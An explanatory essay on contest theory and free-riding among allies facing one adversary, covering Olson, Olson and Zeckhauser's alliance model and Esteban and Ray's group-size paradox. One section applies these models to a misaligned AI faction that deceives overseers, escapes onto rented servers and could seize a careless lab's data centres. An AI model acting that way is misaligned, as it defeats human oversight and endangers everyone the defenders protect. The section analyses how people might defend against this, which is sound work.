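# Free-Riding in Coalitions That Face a Single Adversary

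## Contests, coalitions and the incentive to leave defence to others

Free-riding means contributing less to a common effort because other people's contributions also benefit you. Economists study it with models of contests, and one of the simplest cases is many allies facing a single opponent. Members of a military alliance are in this position when they set their defence budgets. AI developers, governments and firms would be too if they had to guard against AI systems that acted together against them.

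Suppose ten villages share a valley that a raider can enter only through one pass. Each village has a harvest worth 100. If the pass falls, all ten lose their harvests, and the raider, who burns what he cannot carry, gets goods worth 100. Each village can pay for men to hold the pass, but a village that pays for none still keeps its harvest if the other villages' men hold it. How much will the ten villages spend, and how likely are they to win?

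### The terms

*An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge textbook, defines a contest as any situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. Wars, lawsuits, elections and patent races are examples. Neither the winner nor the loser recovers what they spend, whereas in an ordinary purchase a buyer who gets nothing pays nothing.

An actor's stake is how much more winning is worth to them than losing. Each village has a stake of 100. The raider would destroy ten times that much, but his stake is also 100 because what he burns is worth nothing to him.

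A contest success function turns the two sides' efforts into a chance of winning. In its simplest form, a side's chance is its share of total effort. If the villages together put in X units of effort and the raider puts in Y, the pass holds with probability X/(X+Y), as if each unit were a raffle ticket. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, treats this lottery as one case of a wider family, in which a number r sets how sharply the odds respond to a lead in effort. The lottery is the case r = 1. When r is infinite, the contest is an auction that the side that puts in more effort wins for certain.

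The safety of the pass is a group-specific public good, which every member of the winning side enjoys fully, whether or not they contributed. Leininger, whose paper sets out the basic model in full, uses the example of the rivalry between Bonn and Berlin to be the capital of reunified Germany. Everyone in the winning city gained, including those who had done nothing to help. If the prize were cash, the winners would have to divide it, and each extra ally would shrink the shares. In *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026) note that winning a public good is worth the same to a member whatever the size of the group. They count the resulting temptation to free-ride as a key difference between contests among groups and contests among individuals.

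The raider is a unified adversary. He alone chooses his effort, so he has nobody to free-ride on. The villages are a divided coalition because, although they all want the pass to hold, each decides separately how much to contribute to its defence.

### The model, step by step

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, were the first to analyse contests of this kind. (Rent-seeking is spending to capture a benefit rather than to produce one.) Leininger (2002), in *Contests over Public Goods*, restates their model for two groups of any size in which everyone has the same stake. The valley is the case in which one group has a single member. The model is no harder to analyse if the two sides have different stakes.

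Call each defender's stake v and the attacker's stake V. A unit of effort costs 1 to anyone. A defender who spends x, as part of a coalition total of X, can expect

v × X/(X+Y) − x,

which is the stake times the chance of keeping it, minus the defender's own spending. The attacker can expect V × Y/(X+Y) − Y. Everybody chooses at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by moving alone.

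Take a defender who is deciding whether to pay for one more unit. A small increase in X raises the coalition's chance at a rate of Y/(X+Y)² per unit. To this defender that is worth v times as much, and it costs 1. The defender therefore adds effort until the gain has fallen to the cost:

v × Y/(X+Y)² = 1.

The attacker does the same sum from the other side:

V × X/(X+Y)² = 1.

These are the first-order conditions. Both left-hand sides equal 1, so they equal each other. The squared term cancels and leaves vY = VX, or

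X/Y = v/V.

The number of defenders does not appear in the ratio, because each defender counts only its own stake and the gain from another unit depends only on the two totals. The coalition's chance of winning is v/(v+V), the same as a single defender would have alone. Substituting the ratio back into the conditions gives the totals X = v²V/(v+V)² and Y = vV²/(v+V)².

So if the raider's stake were 300, the pass would hold one time in four, however many villages the valley had. The ratio X/Y is still v/V for any r between 0 and 1, not just under the raffle rule. A smaller r moves the odds closer to even, but the number of villages still doesn't affect them.

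Leininger's version, with every stake equal to V, has each side spending V/4 and winning half the time, however many people are on it.

### Ten against one

With every stake at 100, the formulas give X = 25 for the ten villages' total spending and Y = 25 for the raider's, so the pass holds half the time. One more unit from the villages would raise their chance by about one percentage point. This would be worth 10 to the valley as a whole but only 1 to the village that paid for it, which is what the unit would cost, so no village has a reason to spend more.

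If a council decides for all ten members and takes all ten harvests into account, the coalition behaves like a single defender with a stake of 1,000, and the same formulas apply.

| | Acting separately | Acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's total effort | 25 | 83 |
| Attacker's effort | 25 | 8 |
| Coalition's chance of winning | 50% | 91% |
| Expected harvests kept, minus the coalition's spending | 475 | 826 |

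The difference in the last row, about 351, is the loss from free-riding. An extra 58 units of effort would save harvests worth 409 on average, but ten villages that choose separately don't make that effort. The gap widens as the number of villages grows. A hundred villages acting as one would hold the pass 99% of the time, while a hundred acting separately would still hold it half the time. Katz and colleagues commented on how little the public spends, in their model, to win a public good. In the valley, ten villages acting separately put in 25 units of effort in total to protect harvests worth 1,000.

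Some of the gain from unity comes from the raider's response. If he had kept spending 25, the council would have spent about 133 and won 84% of the time. But he would waste most of that money against such a strong defence, so he cuts back to 8, and the council wins more often while spending less.

Epstein and Mealem, in *Cooperation and Effort in Group Contests*, found the same discouragement in a related model, in which each member's effort has diminishing returns. They compared groups whose members choose separately with groups in which a leader sets everyone's effort for the joint benefit. When both groups have leaders, the group that had more free-riding to eliminate gains the advantage. In one example, two players face a group of 32, and each of the two has four times as much at stake as any opponent. When both groups acquire leaders, each of the two players exerts less effort, and by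 the paper's formulas the pair's chance of winning falls from a third to a ninth.

The council's plan is hard to keep to, though. Each village contributes about 8.3. Suppose one village secretly sends nothing while the other nine and the raider carry on as planned. The chance of holding the pass falls from 90.9% to 90.0%, so that village loses about 0.9 in expected harvest but saves 8.3. Every village has the same incentive to default. If they all act on it, and the raider adjusts, the valley ends up back at 25 against 25.

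### Why an eleventh village changes nothing

An example helps explain why ten defenders do no better than one. Suppose an eleventh village, also with a harvest of 100, moves into the valley, where each of the ten already there contributes 2.5 to defence. If the newcomer also contributes 2.5, the total rises to 27.5, and the next unit of effort is worth only about 0.91 to any village, less than the 1 it costs. Each village therefore gains by contributing less, until the total is back at 25. With an even split, each of the eleven now contributes about 2.27, so the newcomer's contribution is offset by an equal combined reduction from the other ten.

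Leininger explains the exact match by two effects that cancel in this model. As the group grows, free-riding gets worse, but the prize is also worth more to the group as a whole because more people enjoy it.

Outside help is offset in the same way. If a friendly king sent the villages soldiers worth 10 units, they would cut their own spending by 10 and the odds would not change. Only a gift of more than 25 would improve the odds, and the villages would then spend nothing of their own.

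The model determines the villages' total contribution but not how they divide it. Leininger gives an even split, V/4 divided by the number of members, and calls the equilibrium unique. But the first-order condition is the same for every village and depends only on totals, so it also holds when one village contributes the whole 25 and the other nine contribute nothing. Sheremeta likewise notes that potentially all but one member of a group could free-ride. The contributing village then nets 25 on average, while each of the others nets 50. The model does not determine which village contributes, and real villages might argue over this for years.

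### What the result takes for granted

Several simplifications hold this up, and the disputes about coalitions are mostly disputes about whether they are reasonable.

Each unit of effort costs the same, so a village's twentieth soldier costs as much as its first. If each additional soldier cost more than the last, spreading the burden over more villages would make defence cheaper, and the number of villages would matter. Leininger also reports an objection from Riaz, Shogren and Johnson, who let people weigh the public good against private goods and proved that total effort then rises with group size. He replies that their model is no longer a proper contest, but this is a point about classification and does not show that their assumptions about people are less realistic than his.

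The villages in the coalition have equal stakes. If one had a harvest of 200 and the rest had 100, the first-order condition could hold only for the richest village, which would pay for the whole defence. The pass would then hold two times in three. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, derive a similar pattern for a harder case, in which some members of a group would be worse off if their own side won. In their example, a region competes to host an airport, and some residents want the jobs while others object to the noise. Depending on the numbers, the only people who spend anything are either the strongest supporter on each side or the strongest opponent, who spends to sabotage the bid. The villages have no reason to sabotage their own defence, since all of them want the raider kept out.

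When efforts add up, a soldier from any village is as good as a soldier from any other. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares this case with the weakest-link case, in which a system is only as reliable as its least careful contributor. There is also the best-shot case, in which only the largest effort counts.

In the basic model, each village cares only about its own harvest and spending. Sheremeta points out that predictions about group contests usually assume pure self-interest, along with full rationality and correct beliefs about what others will do. In the second half of his paper, Leininger shows how much the outcome depends on motive. He supposes that people try to do better than the average player, instead of doing as well as they can for themselves. A village that spends more then gains on the raider but falls behind its neighbours, who get the same protection without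 paying for it. In his solution, the larger group spends less in total than the smaller one, and its chance of winning equals the smaller group's share of the combined head count. For ten against one, that is one in eleven, or about 9%. Whether real allies care about such comparisons, or are instead more generous to each other than the basic model allows, is an empirical question.

The model assumes a unified opponent, which matters because such an opponent acts on the combined stake of its members. Suppose the valley faced a band of ten raiders, each hoping for loot worth 100 that he need not share with the others. If every raider chose his effort separately, the band would free-ride exactly as the villages do, spending 25 in total, and the odds would be even. If a chief chose for all ten, the band's stake would be 1,000. It would spend about 83 against the villages' 8, and the pass would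 hold only 9% of the time. Unity therefore greatly helps an adversary with many members who each have something to gain, but makes no difference to a lone raider.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to pursue their common interests less effectively than small ones. According to *Contests between Groups* (2024), a textbook chapter, whether this is true depends on the kind of prize and the cost of effort. Some economists conclude that larger coalitions win anyway. Others point to how members' contributions combine, or to how people and institutions get allies to contribute their share. A simpler explanation is that a coalition with most of the resources can waste a large part of them and still win.

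## The case that a divided coalition underinvests

### Why a group can fail to buy what all its members want

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group can agree unanimously that something is worth having and still not buy it, because a member who contributes pays the full cost of the contribution and gets only part of the benefit. This contradicted the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it much as an individual acts on their own interest.

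Suppose a watchtower would cost 30 and be worth 100 in total to the people living around it. If one landowner would get 40 of that 100, she gains by building the tower at her own expense, even though her neighbours will use it for free. Olson called a group with such a member privileged. If ten farmers would each get 10, none of them will build it alone, but they can see who has paid, so they may agree to pay 3 each. Olson called this an intermediate group and thought the tower might or might not be built. If a thousand households would each get 0.1, one household's refusal makes no visible difference to the others, so none of them has a reason to react. Olson called this a latent group and expected it to do nothing without selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on each member's own contribution. That is why states levy taxes instead of asking for donations, and why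 unions press for compulsory membership.

Olson's reasoning also gives the size of the shortfall when the group can buy more or less of the good. A member who gets a fraction F of the group's benefit keeps buying until F times the group's gain from another unit equals the unit's cost. The ten villages therefore stopped when the valley would still have gained ten times the cost of another unit, and a hundred villages would stop when it would still gain a hundred times the cost. Olson also expected large groups to do badly because any one member, or a few together, is less likely to have enough at stake to act, and because organising everybody costs more as the group grows.

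In the valley, the odds of holding the pass stayed even as villages were added, because each brought its own harvest to defend. Adding members does more harm when they split a fixed total. If the ten villages' harvests, worth 1,000 in all, were divided among a hundred villages, each would have only 10 at stake, and the pass would hold 9% of the time.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had described the fixed-total case at the start of the twentieth century, in his *Manual of Political Economy*, to explain why producers win protective tariffs so easily. In his example, a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one man. He works hard for it, they hardly resist, and he probably gets his way. Under the raffle rule, the result is more lopsided than Pareto described. The thousand spend about a tenth of a centime between them and win about one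 time in a thousand. The man doesn't have to work hard, because spending about one franc is enough. If the thousand acted as one, each side would spend 250 francs and the odds would be even.

### Allies who each buy their own defence

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the argument to states. Critics of NATO complained that its large members, above all the United States, seemed to bear too much of the cost, and that the alliance kept failing to raise the number of divisions its members had called necessary. Olson and Zeckhauser asked whether national interest alone would produce this pattern, which some observers attributed to American virtue and other countries' irresponsibility.

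Their model leaves out the enemy's response. Defence is a public good for the allies, and a unit of it costs c whichever ally buys it. Each ally takes the others' spending as given and decides how much to add. Defence that others have bought works like a rise in income, so the ally spends part of the gain on other things and cuts its own military budget. The alliance is in equilibrium when each ally is spending the amount it would choose given what the others spend.

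Write b₁ for what one more unit of defence is worth to the first ally, b₂ for the second, and so on. An ally that contributes at all keeps buying until its own benefit has fallen to the cost. If all N allies contribute, they stop at

b₁ = b₂ = … = b_N = c.

The best total for the alliance as a whole is the one at which

b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N = c.

Three contributing allies therefore stop adding defence when another unit would be worth 3c to them jointly but cost only c. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that an alliance always has too little defence as long as allies other than the one deciding how much to contribute place any value on more of it.

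To show how the burden falls, they imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defense and Little Atlantis would buy 40. If both kept buying these amounts as allies, each would have 140 units, and another unit would be worth less to either country than it costs. So both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to 100. Little Atlantis wanted only 40, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all 100.

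That version ignores the windfall effect, which makes the outcome less extreme. But suppose the two countries differ only in size, Big Atlantis having twice the people and twice the income, and suppose it provides twice as much defence, as proportional shares would require. Individual citizens of the two countries are then equally well off and value another unit equally, so the unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis as a whole. It costs both countries the same. Either Big Atlantis wants more or Little Atlantis wants less, and the shares move away from proportion. (NATO's larger members did tend to spend a bigger part of their income on defence in 1964.)

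The shares stay in proportion if allies spend none of the windfall on anything else. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that countries in an all-out war come close to this. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces added more and more to the Allied side. By their reasoning, the allies' total effort still falls short of what would be best for them jointly.

### When one ally pays for everything

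If the adversary chooses its own effort and unit costs are constant, the Atlantis result holds exactly. Suppose each unit of effort costs 1, and three allies with stakes of 200, 100 and 50 face an adversary with a stake of 100. The ally with 100 at stake would contribute in equilibrium only if another unit of effort were worth exactly 1 to it. That unit would then be worth 2 to the ally with 200 at stake, which would keep adding effort until another unit was worth only 1 to it. At that point, another unit is worth 0.50 to the middle ally and 0.25 to the smallest, so neither contributes.

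Baik and Lee prove the general result this way. The equilibrium is unique, so the allies, unlike equal villages, can't argue over which equilibrium to choose.

The largest ally spends about 44 and the adversary about 22, and the coalition wins 67% of the time. Its chance of winning would be the same without the two smaller allies. If the three allies acted as one, they would have a combined stake of 350, spend about 60, and win 78% of the time.

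The result also implies that a coalition wins more often when its stakes are unequal. If the three allies split the 350 equally, the coalition would win only 54% of the time, because the highest stake would be about 117.

Two things make this result less extreme in practice. First, the largest ally may run out of money. If it could afford only 20, the middle ally would add 5, and the odds would be even. Second, each added unit of defence may cost more than the last. Olson and Zeckhauser note that calling up soldiers gets more expensive as an army takes a larger share of the population, so a small country can get a fair amount of conventional defence for the first few per cent of its income. They thought this would keep small allies' spending above the very low level in their model, without changing which allies carry more than their share.

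### Sharing the cost of the next unit

Olson and Zeckhauser did not think lecturing the small allies would help, since a small ally that spends little is serving its own interests as well as a large ally that spends a lot. They wanted to change what an extra unit costs each ally. If an ally pays only a share s of each additional unit's full cost c, it wants more until its own benefit from another unit has fallen to s × c. If the shares are proportional to the allies' benefits from another unit, every ally wants to stop at the same total, which is the best one for the alliance. They credit the economist Thomas Schelling with a similar plan, in which the allies fix the percentages and leave the total open. For each unit that a country with a 10% share spends, the other allies then spend nine.

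NATO members already split the cost of their common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. The table shows what such a scheme would do for the three allies. An ally's net result is the expected value of its stake minus its own spending.

| | Each decides alone | All costs shared by stake | Only costs above 44 shared by stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's total spending | 44 | 60 | 60 |
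| Chance of winning | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| Net result, ally with 200 at stake | 89 | 121 | 102 |
| Net result, ally with 100 at stake | 67 | 60 | 73 |
| Net result, ally with 50 at stake | 33 | 30 | 37 |

If the allies share every cost, the coalition reaches its best total, but the two smaller allies end up worse off than when they paid nothing and would have good reason to refuse. If the largest ally keeps paying for the 44 units it would have bought anyway, and the three share only the cost of additional units, all of them gain. This is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's view that reforms could leave everyone better off. The allies still have to agree on the percentages, hold each other to them, and check what everybody has spent, which is easier for a pipeline than for most kinds of defence.

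Their other remedy is union, which removes the problem by turning many deciders into one. They thought a union of only the smaller members would help too. In the three-ally example it wouldn't, because the merged ally would have 150 at stake, less than the largest ally's 200, and would still contribute nothing. When unit costs are constant, a partial union contributes only if it becomes the largest member.

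### Quarrelling over the spoils

So far the allies have been protecting something they can all enjoy at once. If victory brings a prize they have to divide, they have a further reason to hold back. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2003) argue in *Olson vs. Coase* that allies who expect to fight over the prize will value winning it less, and so put less into winning it.

*Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) analyzes this problem for two allies facing one opponent and tests the analysis in a laboratory. Suppose the prize is 450 and the raffle rule applies throughout. If the allies will split the prize equally, each has 225 at stake against the opponent's 450. Together they spend 50 against the opponent's 100 and win a third of the time. If they will have to fight each other for the prize in a second contest, each expects to spend 112.5 in it. Their combined spending there equals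 half the prize, so winning the first contest is worth only 112.5 to each of them. Together they then spend 18 against the opponent's 72 and win one time in five.

If all three had fought separately, each would have expected to gain 50. Two allies who split the prize peacefully also expect 50 each, while their opponent's expected gain rises to 200. If the allies will fight each other over the prize, they expect 13.5 each and the opponent expects 288. Yet people and states do form alliances, which economists call the alliance formation puzzle. Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock proposed one explanation in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (2009), which is that allying can benefit the allies when the limits on what each side can spend are neither too tight nor too loose.

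In the experiment, 240 students in Munich played twelve rounds for real money, with new partners and opponents drawn from a small pool each round. In one version, the allies split the prize of 450 equally. In another, they had to fight each other for it. A third version doubled the prize, which roughly doubled everyone's effort, so the players were responding to the money. In the last version, two players who had never been allies fought each other for the 450, as a benchmark for how hard strangers fight.

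The results changed between versions of the paper. In the 2010 working paper, two allies who would share the prize peacefully spent about 148 between them in the later rounds, against 137 for the lone opponent, while the theory predicted 50 against 100. Having to fight over the prize afterwards did not significantly lower the allies' effort. Both results count against the theory, although players in such experiments usually overspend, perhaps because they enjoy winning. But the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a press release on the published study, reports that two allies together put in only half the lone opponent's effort, and less still when they expected a fight over the spoils. Because the two accounts differ so much, the experiment can't settle whether an expected quarrel weakens an alliance. In both accounts,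 winning together did not make allies gentler with each other. Former allies fought about as hard as strangers in the working paper, and harder than strangers in the press release.

A follow-up by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) supports the theory more clearly. Allies were more likely to fight over the prize when a peaceful split would be unequal, and expecting this fight made the alliance less successful against the outside enemy. Non-binding promises not to attack each other didn't make peace more likely. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players choose whether to ally. Weakly motivated players had an incentive to join and free-ride on strongly motivated players, who preferred to stand alone. However, players who had chosen their alliance put in some extra effort.

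Distrust can also lead allies to keep larger forces. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that this happens because an army that helps against the common enemy is also useful against a neighbour. Portugal kept extra troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, but they may also have strengthened NATO. An expected conflict between allies therefore does the most harm to the common effort when what they spend on that effort would be no use to them in the later conflict.

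### Labs, states and firms against an AI faction

Suppose the adversary is a misaligned AI faction, meaning AI systems that together pursue aims their developers and users do not want. Several defences against it would be public goods. If a lab publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its overseers, every other lab can use it. Fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs that software. Hunting down a copy of a model that has escaped onto rented servers, or stockpiling vaccines against an engineered disease, also protects others. Whoever provides these defences gets a small part of the benefit. By contrast, a lab that watches its own systems protects its own customers and reputation, so one would expect labs to do more of that. The argument predicts the worst shortfall in defences that mostly help outsiders.

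This case is closer to Pareto's francs than to the valley, because what humanity has to lose is roughly a fixed total that borders and company boundaries divide up. If only the highest stake counts, the odds depend on the largest share any one actor holds. That actor is most likely the government of a large, rich country, which has the lives and property of all its citizens to consider. A company deciding for its shareholders has much less at stake. But even a government with a quarter of the total ignores the other three quarters. If the faction valued winning as much as all of humanity valued stopping it, that government would hold out one time in five, while a united humanity would hold out one time in two.

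Rivalry makes underinvestment worse, because researchers and computing power that a lab devotes to the common defence are not building its next product, and a rival may use the time to overtake it. This raises the marginal cost of defence in the first-order condition. If the ground lost for each unit of defence is worth as much to the lab as the unit's direct cost, the lab behaves as if its stake were half as large, and the odds X/Y also fall by half.

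Labs and states may also expect to fight over the spoils, because even if people keep AI under control, someone will own the most capable systems. Olson and Zeckhauser's point about distrust is somewhat reassuring for armies, since a wary ally builds forces that also serve the alliance. It is much less reassuring here, because a lab tries to beat other labs by building a more capable AI, and if that AI turned out to be misaligned, it would be on the adversary's side.

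Labs also disagree about the danger itself. According to Olson and Zeckhauser, if two allies have equal incomes and one is more worried about the enemy, the worried one pays a larger share of the cost than it gets of the benefits. Labs that think a takeover is likely would do the defensive work while the labs that think it far-fetched continued as before. The worried labs couldn't threaten to leave the others undefended, because an ally that falls strengthens the enemy. If a careless lab lost control of its systems, the faction might gain its data centres.

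The case is weaker if the danger becomes obvious in time, since people might then behave as Britain did in 1941. It also depends on two disputed assumptions, that the faction acts as one and that human efforts simply add up.

### A dominant member

Olson's landowner builds the watchtower without help, and a coalition with a large enough member might likewise rely on that member. If one ally has 1,000 at stake and the others have 150 between them, the large ally alone wins 91% of the time against an adversary with 100 at stake. If all the allies acted as one, they would win 92% of the time. Free-riding still happens, but it hardly affects the odds. On this view, the outcome for AI depends on whether some state or lab has enough at stake, and enough resources, to take on the adversary alone.

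In the three-ally example, the largest ally has 57% of the total stake but pays the entire cost. After paying, it expects to keep 44% of its stake, while each of the other two expects to keep 67% of its own. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

The largest ally would do better if it could commit to spending nothing. The middle ally would then spend 25, the odds would be even, and the largest ally would expect 100 instead of 89. But once the middle ally had spent its 25, another unit of spending would be worth 2 to the largest ally and cost it 1, so the largest ally would start spending after all. Because the middle ally knows this, it waits for the largest ally to spend.

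Olson and Zeckhauser found the same weakness in real bargaining. Few would have believed the United States if it had threatened to disarm to make its allies pay, because disarming might have been an irreversible mistake. A large ally also gains little by bargaining hard, because a small country's extra contribution is small. Signing a treaty weakens the large ally's position further, because it gives up the threat to leave the others undefended before anyone has agreed how to split the cost.

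A leader in a race is also at a disadvantage because its rivals can put what they save into catching up. If this left the largest ally with less to defend and cut its stake from 200 to 150, the coalition's chance would fall from 67% to 60%. The leader may get a bigger say over policy in return for its contribution. But in Olson and Zeckhauser's account, the allies who give way on policy then value the alliance less and contribute even less to it.

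## The case that larger coalitions win anyway

Olson claimed that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the amount of a collective good that would be best for it, and that a large group ends up with less of the good than a small one. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that the second claim does not follow from the first. Each member of a large group may contribute less than a member of a small group while the group as a whole contributes more, because it has more contributors.

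Ostriches leave some of the watching to others in their group, yet larger groups keep a better watch. *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2011) cites Bertram's 1980 finding that each ostrich in a larger group spends less of its time with its head up, but at least one head is up for a larger share of the time.

### How much a member cuts back

The disagreement is over how a member responds when the others contribute one more unit. In the valley, each extra unit from one village led the others together to cut back by a full unit, so the total stayed at 25. Chamberlin points out that this is the only case Olson considered in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson and Zeckhauser later took into account that protection bought by others is a windfall to an ally, who therefore cuts back by less than a unit. A newcomer's contribution then raises the total.

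Chamberlin calls this the income effect and contrasts it with a congestion effect, in which people who share a good leave less of it for each other. He concludes that total provision rises with group size if newcomers can use the good without leaving less for others, and falls if whatever they use is lost to existing members. McGuire analysed the first kind of good in the same year, in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*. Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, showed that the total in McGuire's model rises with group size under a mild assumption about people's preferences. In laboratory experiments, Isaac and Walker (1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return from a contribution shrank, but found no effect of numbers alone.

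The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, make the same point in terms of cost. They imagine a university department whose members must share every computer terminal anyone buys. In a department of ten, a $500 terminal gives the buyer a tenth of its use, so she buys it only if full use is worth more than $5,000 to her. In a department of a hundred, full use would have to be worth more than $50,000. Olson's prediction holds here because the cost of serving everybody grows with the number of people. But defending a border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it, so the number of other beneficiaries doesn't affect whether a contribution is worth its cost to the person making it.

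More members then make it more likely that somebody will pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred is keen enough and rich enough to connect a whole university to an international network. Oliver and Marwell calculate that somebody will pay at about 10% of sites with ten users, about 60% of sites with a hundred, and almost every site with a thousand. A larger coalition is also more likely to include a member with a very high stake, which helps when only the member with the highest stake contributes.

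Oliver and Marwell also show that a larger group may need fewer contributors. If a software package costs $125 and each person will give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the amounts people will give vary around $5, a group of 100 can buy it with contributions from its 20 most generous members, and a group of 10,000 needs only 16.

Studies of riots and campus protests suggest that collective action is more common in larger groups. In Spilerman's study of the American riots of the 1960s, the size of a city's Black population predicted disorder better than anything else he measured. Scott and El-Assal found that the size of the student body predicted campus demonstrations. These findings count against the idea that large groups do nothing, but the studies measured how often people acted, not whether they got what they wanted.

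### Esteban and Ray's model

Chamberlin's groups have no opponent. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray had several groups compete under the raffle rule. They also allowed the prize to be partly public and partly private, and each extra unit of effort to burden its contributor more than the last.

Take a region that is campaigning for autonomy. If it succeeds, everybody in the region enjoys self-government in full, but they have to divide the oil revenue. Write B for what self-government is worth to each person, M for the total oil revenue and n for the number of people. Each member's stake is then

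w = B + M/n.

A member who puts in effort x pays a cost c(x), and c′(x) is the marginal cost, the cost of a little more effort. If the group's chance of winning is p and all the groups together put in A units, the member adds effort until

w × (1−p)/A = c′(x).

This is the villages' first-order condition again, except that the right side is no longer always 1.

The cost elasticity, a, is the percentage by which marginal cost rises when effort rises by 1%. At a = 0, every unit of effort costs the same, as in the valley. At a = 1, marginal cost is proportional to effort and total cost is quadratic, so doubling effort quadruples the total cost.

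Pareto's example of a thousand people facing one opponent shows why a = 1 is special. The opponent has a thousand times as much at stake as each of them, so he increases his effort until his marginal cost is a thousand times theirs. With quadratic costs (a = 1), he then exerts a thousand times as much effort as each of them, which equals their combined effort, so the odds are even. The same first-order condition gives the thousand a 9% chance of winning if a = 0.5 and a 91% chance if a = 2, compared with about 0.1% when marginal cost is constant.

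When the prize is mixed, what matters is how much of it each member has to share. Esteban and Ray define the perceived share of publicness as the public part's share of what one member stands to win, which is B/w. They find that a larger group has a better chance of winning whenever

B/w ≥ 1 − a.

Suppose a group grows by 1%. Only the private part of the prize is split more ways, so each member's stake falls by 1 − B/w per cent. At a given level of total effort, each member then reduces effort by about (1 − B/w)/a per cent, which lowers marginal cost by the same percentage as the stake. If that reduction is less than 1%, the added members more than make up for it.

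For example, suppose self-government is worth 1 to each person, the oil is worth 100 in total, and a = 0.5, so the perceived share of publicness has to reach one half before growth helps. In a group of 10, each person's share of the oil is worth 10, and the perceived share of publicness is 9%. In a group of 100, it is exactly one half. Growth therefore lowers a group's chance of winning until it has 100 members and raises it after that. A group of 50 would beat a group of 10 only 42% of the time, while a group of 1,000 would beat a group of 100 about 59% of the time.

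Esteban and Ray's Proposition 1 applies this condition to large and small groups competing in the same contest. Proposition 2 applies it to one group that gains members while its rivals adjust their effort, with the same result. If a is above 1, the condition holds for any prize, even a wholly private one. If a is exactly 1, group size does not affect the odds when the prize is wholly private, as in Pareto's case, but any public component gives the larger group better odds. Olson's prediction holds for groups of every size only if marginal cost is constant and at least part of the prize is private, or if the prize is wholly private and a is below 1.

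Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, reduce this to a simpler rule for two groups. They measure the prize's rivalry on a scale from 0, where every member of the winning group enjoys all of it, to 1, where the members divide all of it. The larger group wins more often if the cost elasticity is greater than the rivalry. With a fully public prize and quadratic costs, a group twice the size of its opponent wins 59% of the time. They also find that the larger group does even better when members' efforts complement each other.

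Winning more often doesn't always make members better off. By Proposition 3, members of larger groups expect more, net of their own effort, if the prize is wholly public, and less if it is wholly private. When a = 2, Pareto's thousand win 91% of the time but expect only about 0.91 francs each, while the one man expects about 63 francs.

This may explain which groups choose to fight. In *Groups in conflict* (2022), Mayoral and Ray predicted that groups in violent conflict would be small when the prize is private, such as oil, and large when it is public, such as civil rights, and they found significant support for this in worldwide data on ethnic groups. However, their data cover the size of the groups that fight, and groups that fight often may not win often.

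### Does effort really get dearer?

Esteban and Ray's case depends on how fast the marginal cost of contributing rises, and they give two reasons to expect it to rise. People who give time have only 24 hours a day, so each further hour takes them away from something more valuable. People who give money usually can't borrow without limit to lobby, so larger donations cut into more important spending. Esteban and Ray infer that poorer people, who give time, will form large lobbies over issues like welfare and job training, while richer people, who can give money, will form small ones over tariffs and tax cuts.

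They also cite the maxim "divide and conquer". If smaller groups were stronger, dividing an opponent would create more effective opposition, yet rulers have followed the maxim almost everywhere. Most lobbies also appeal to some broad category of people, whereas Olson's argument would suggest that citizens split into ever narrower lobbies to keep government transfers for themselves.

The maxim is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ruler who breaks up an opponent may be destroying a single chain of command, which would weaken the opponent on Olson's account too. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz for the view that no modern battle was won against an army twice the size of the winner's, but this evidence has a similar problem. A commander can order soldiers to fight, so the record of battles shows that numbers help, not that they overcome free-riding.

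Kolmar and Rommeswinkel argue that rising costs are a special case of a more general advantage of size, which is that the same total effort can be more effective when more people share it. For example, 100,000 people demonstrating for one hour may get more press attention than 10,000 people demonstrating for ten hours. Size can therefore be an advantage even when every hour costs the same. Large groups are at a disadvantage, however, if doubling everyone's effort less than doubles its effect, because members then have less reason to add to what others are doing. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel find that size makes no difference when neither property is present and all members have equal stakes, as in the valley. When stakes differ, a newcomer improves the group's chance only if the newcomer's own stake is high enough, and the required stake is lower when members' efforts complement each other.

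The field studies that Kolmar and Rommeswinkel review have mixed results. A study of Swedish firms found that larger groups raised less money, while a study of campaigns for local government funding found that larger committees obtained more. Members of larger file-sharing communities were individually less likely to contribute, but the communities provided more in total. These studies differ in what people wanted and what contributing required of them, so they can't show whether size helps in general.

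### Enlarging a coalition and dividing it

In Esteban and Ray's model, every new member brings their own time and money. Size can therefore be a large advantage, because spreading effort over more people keeps each person's marginal cost low. But a coalition can also gain members because its existing resources have been split among more owners. Esteban and Ray did not work out this case, and the formula below is a new derivation that extends their model to it.

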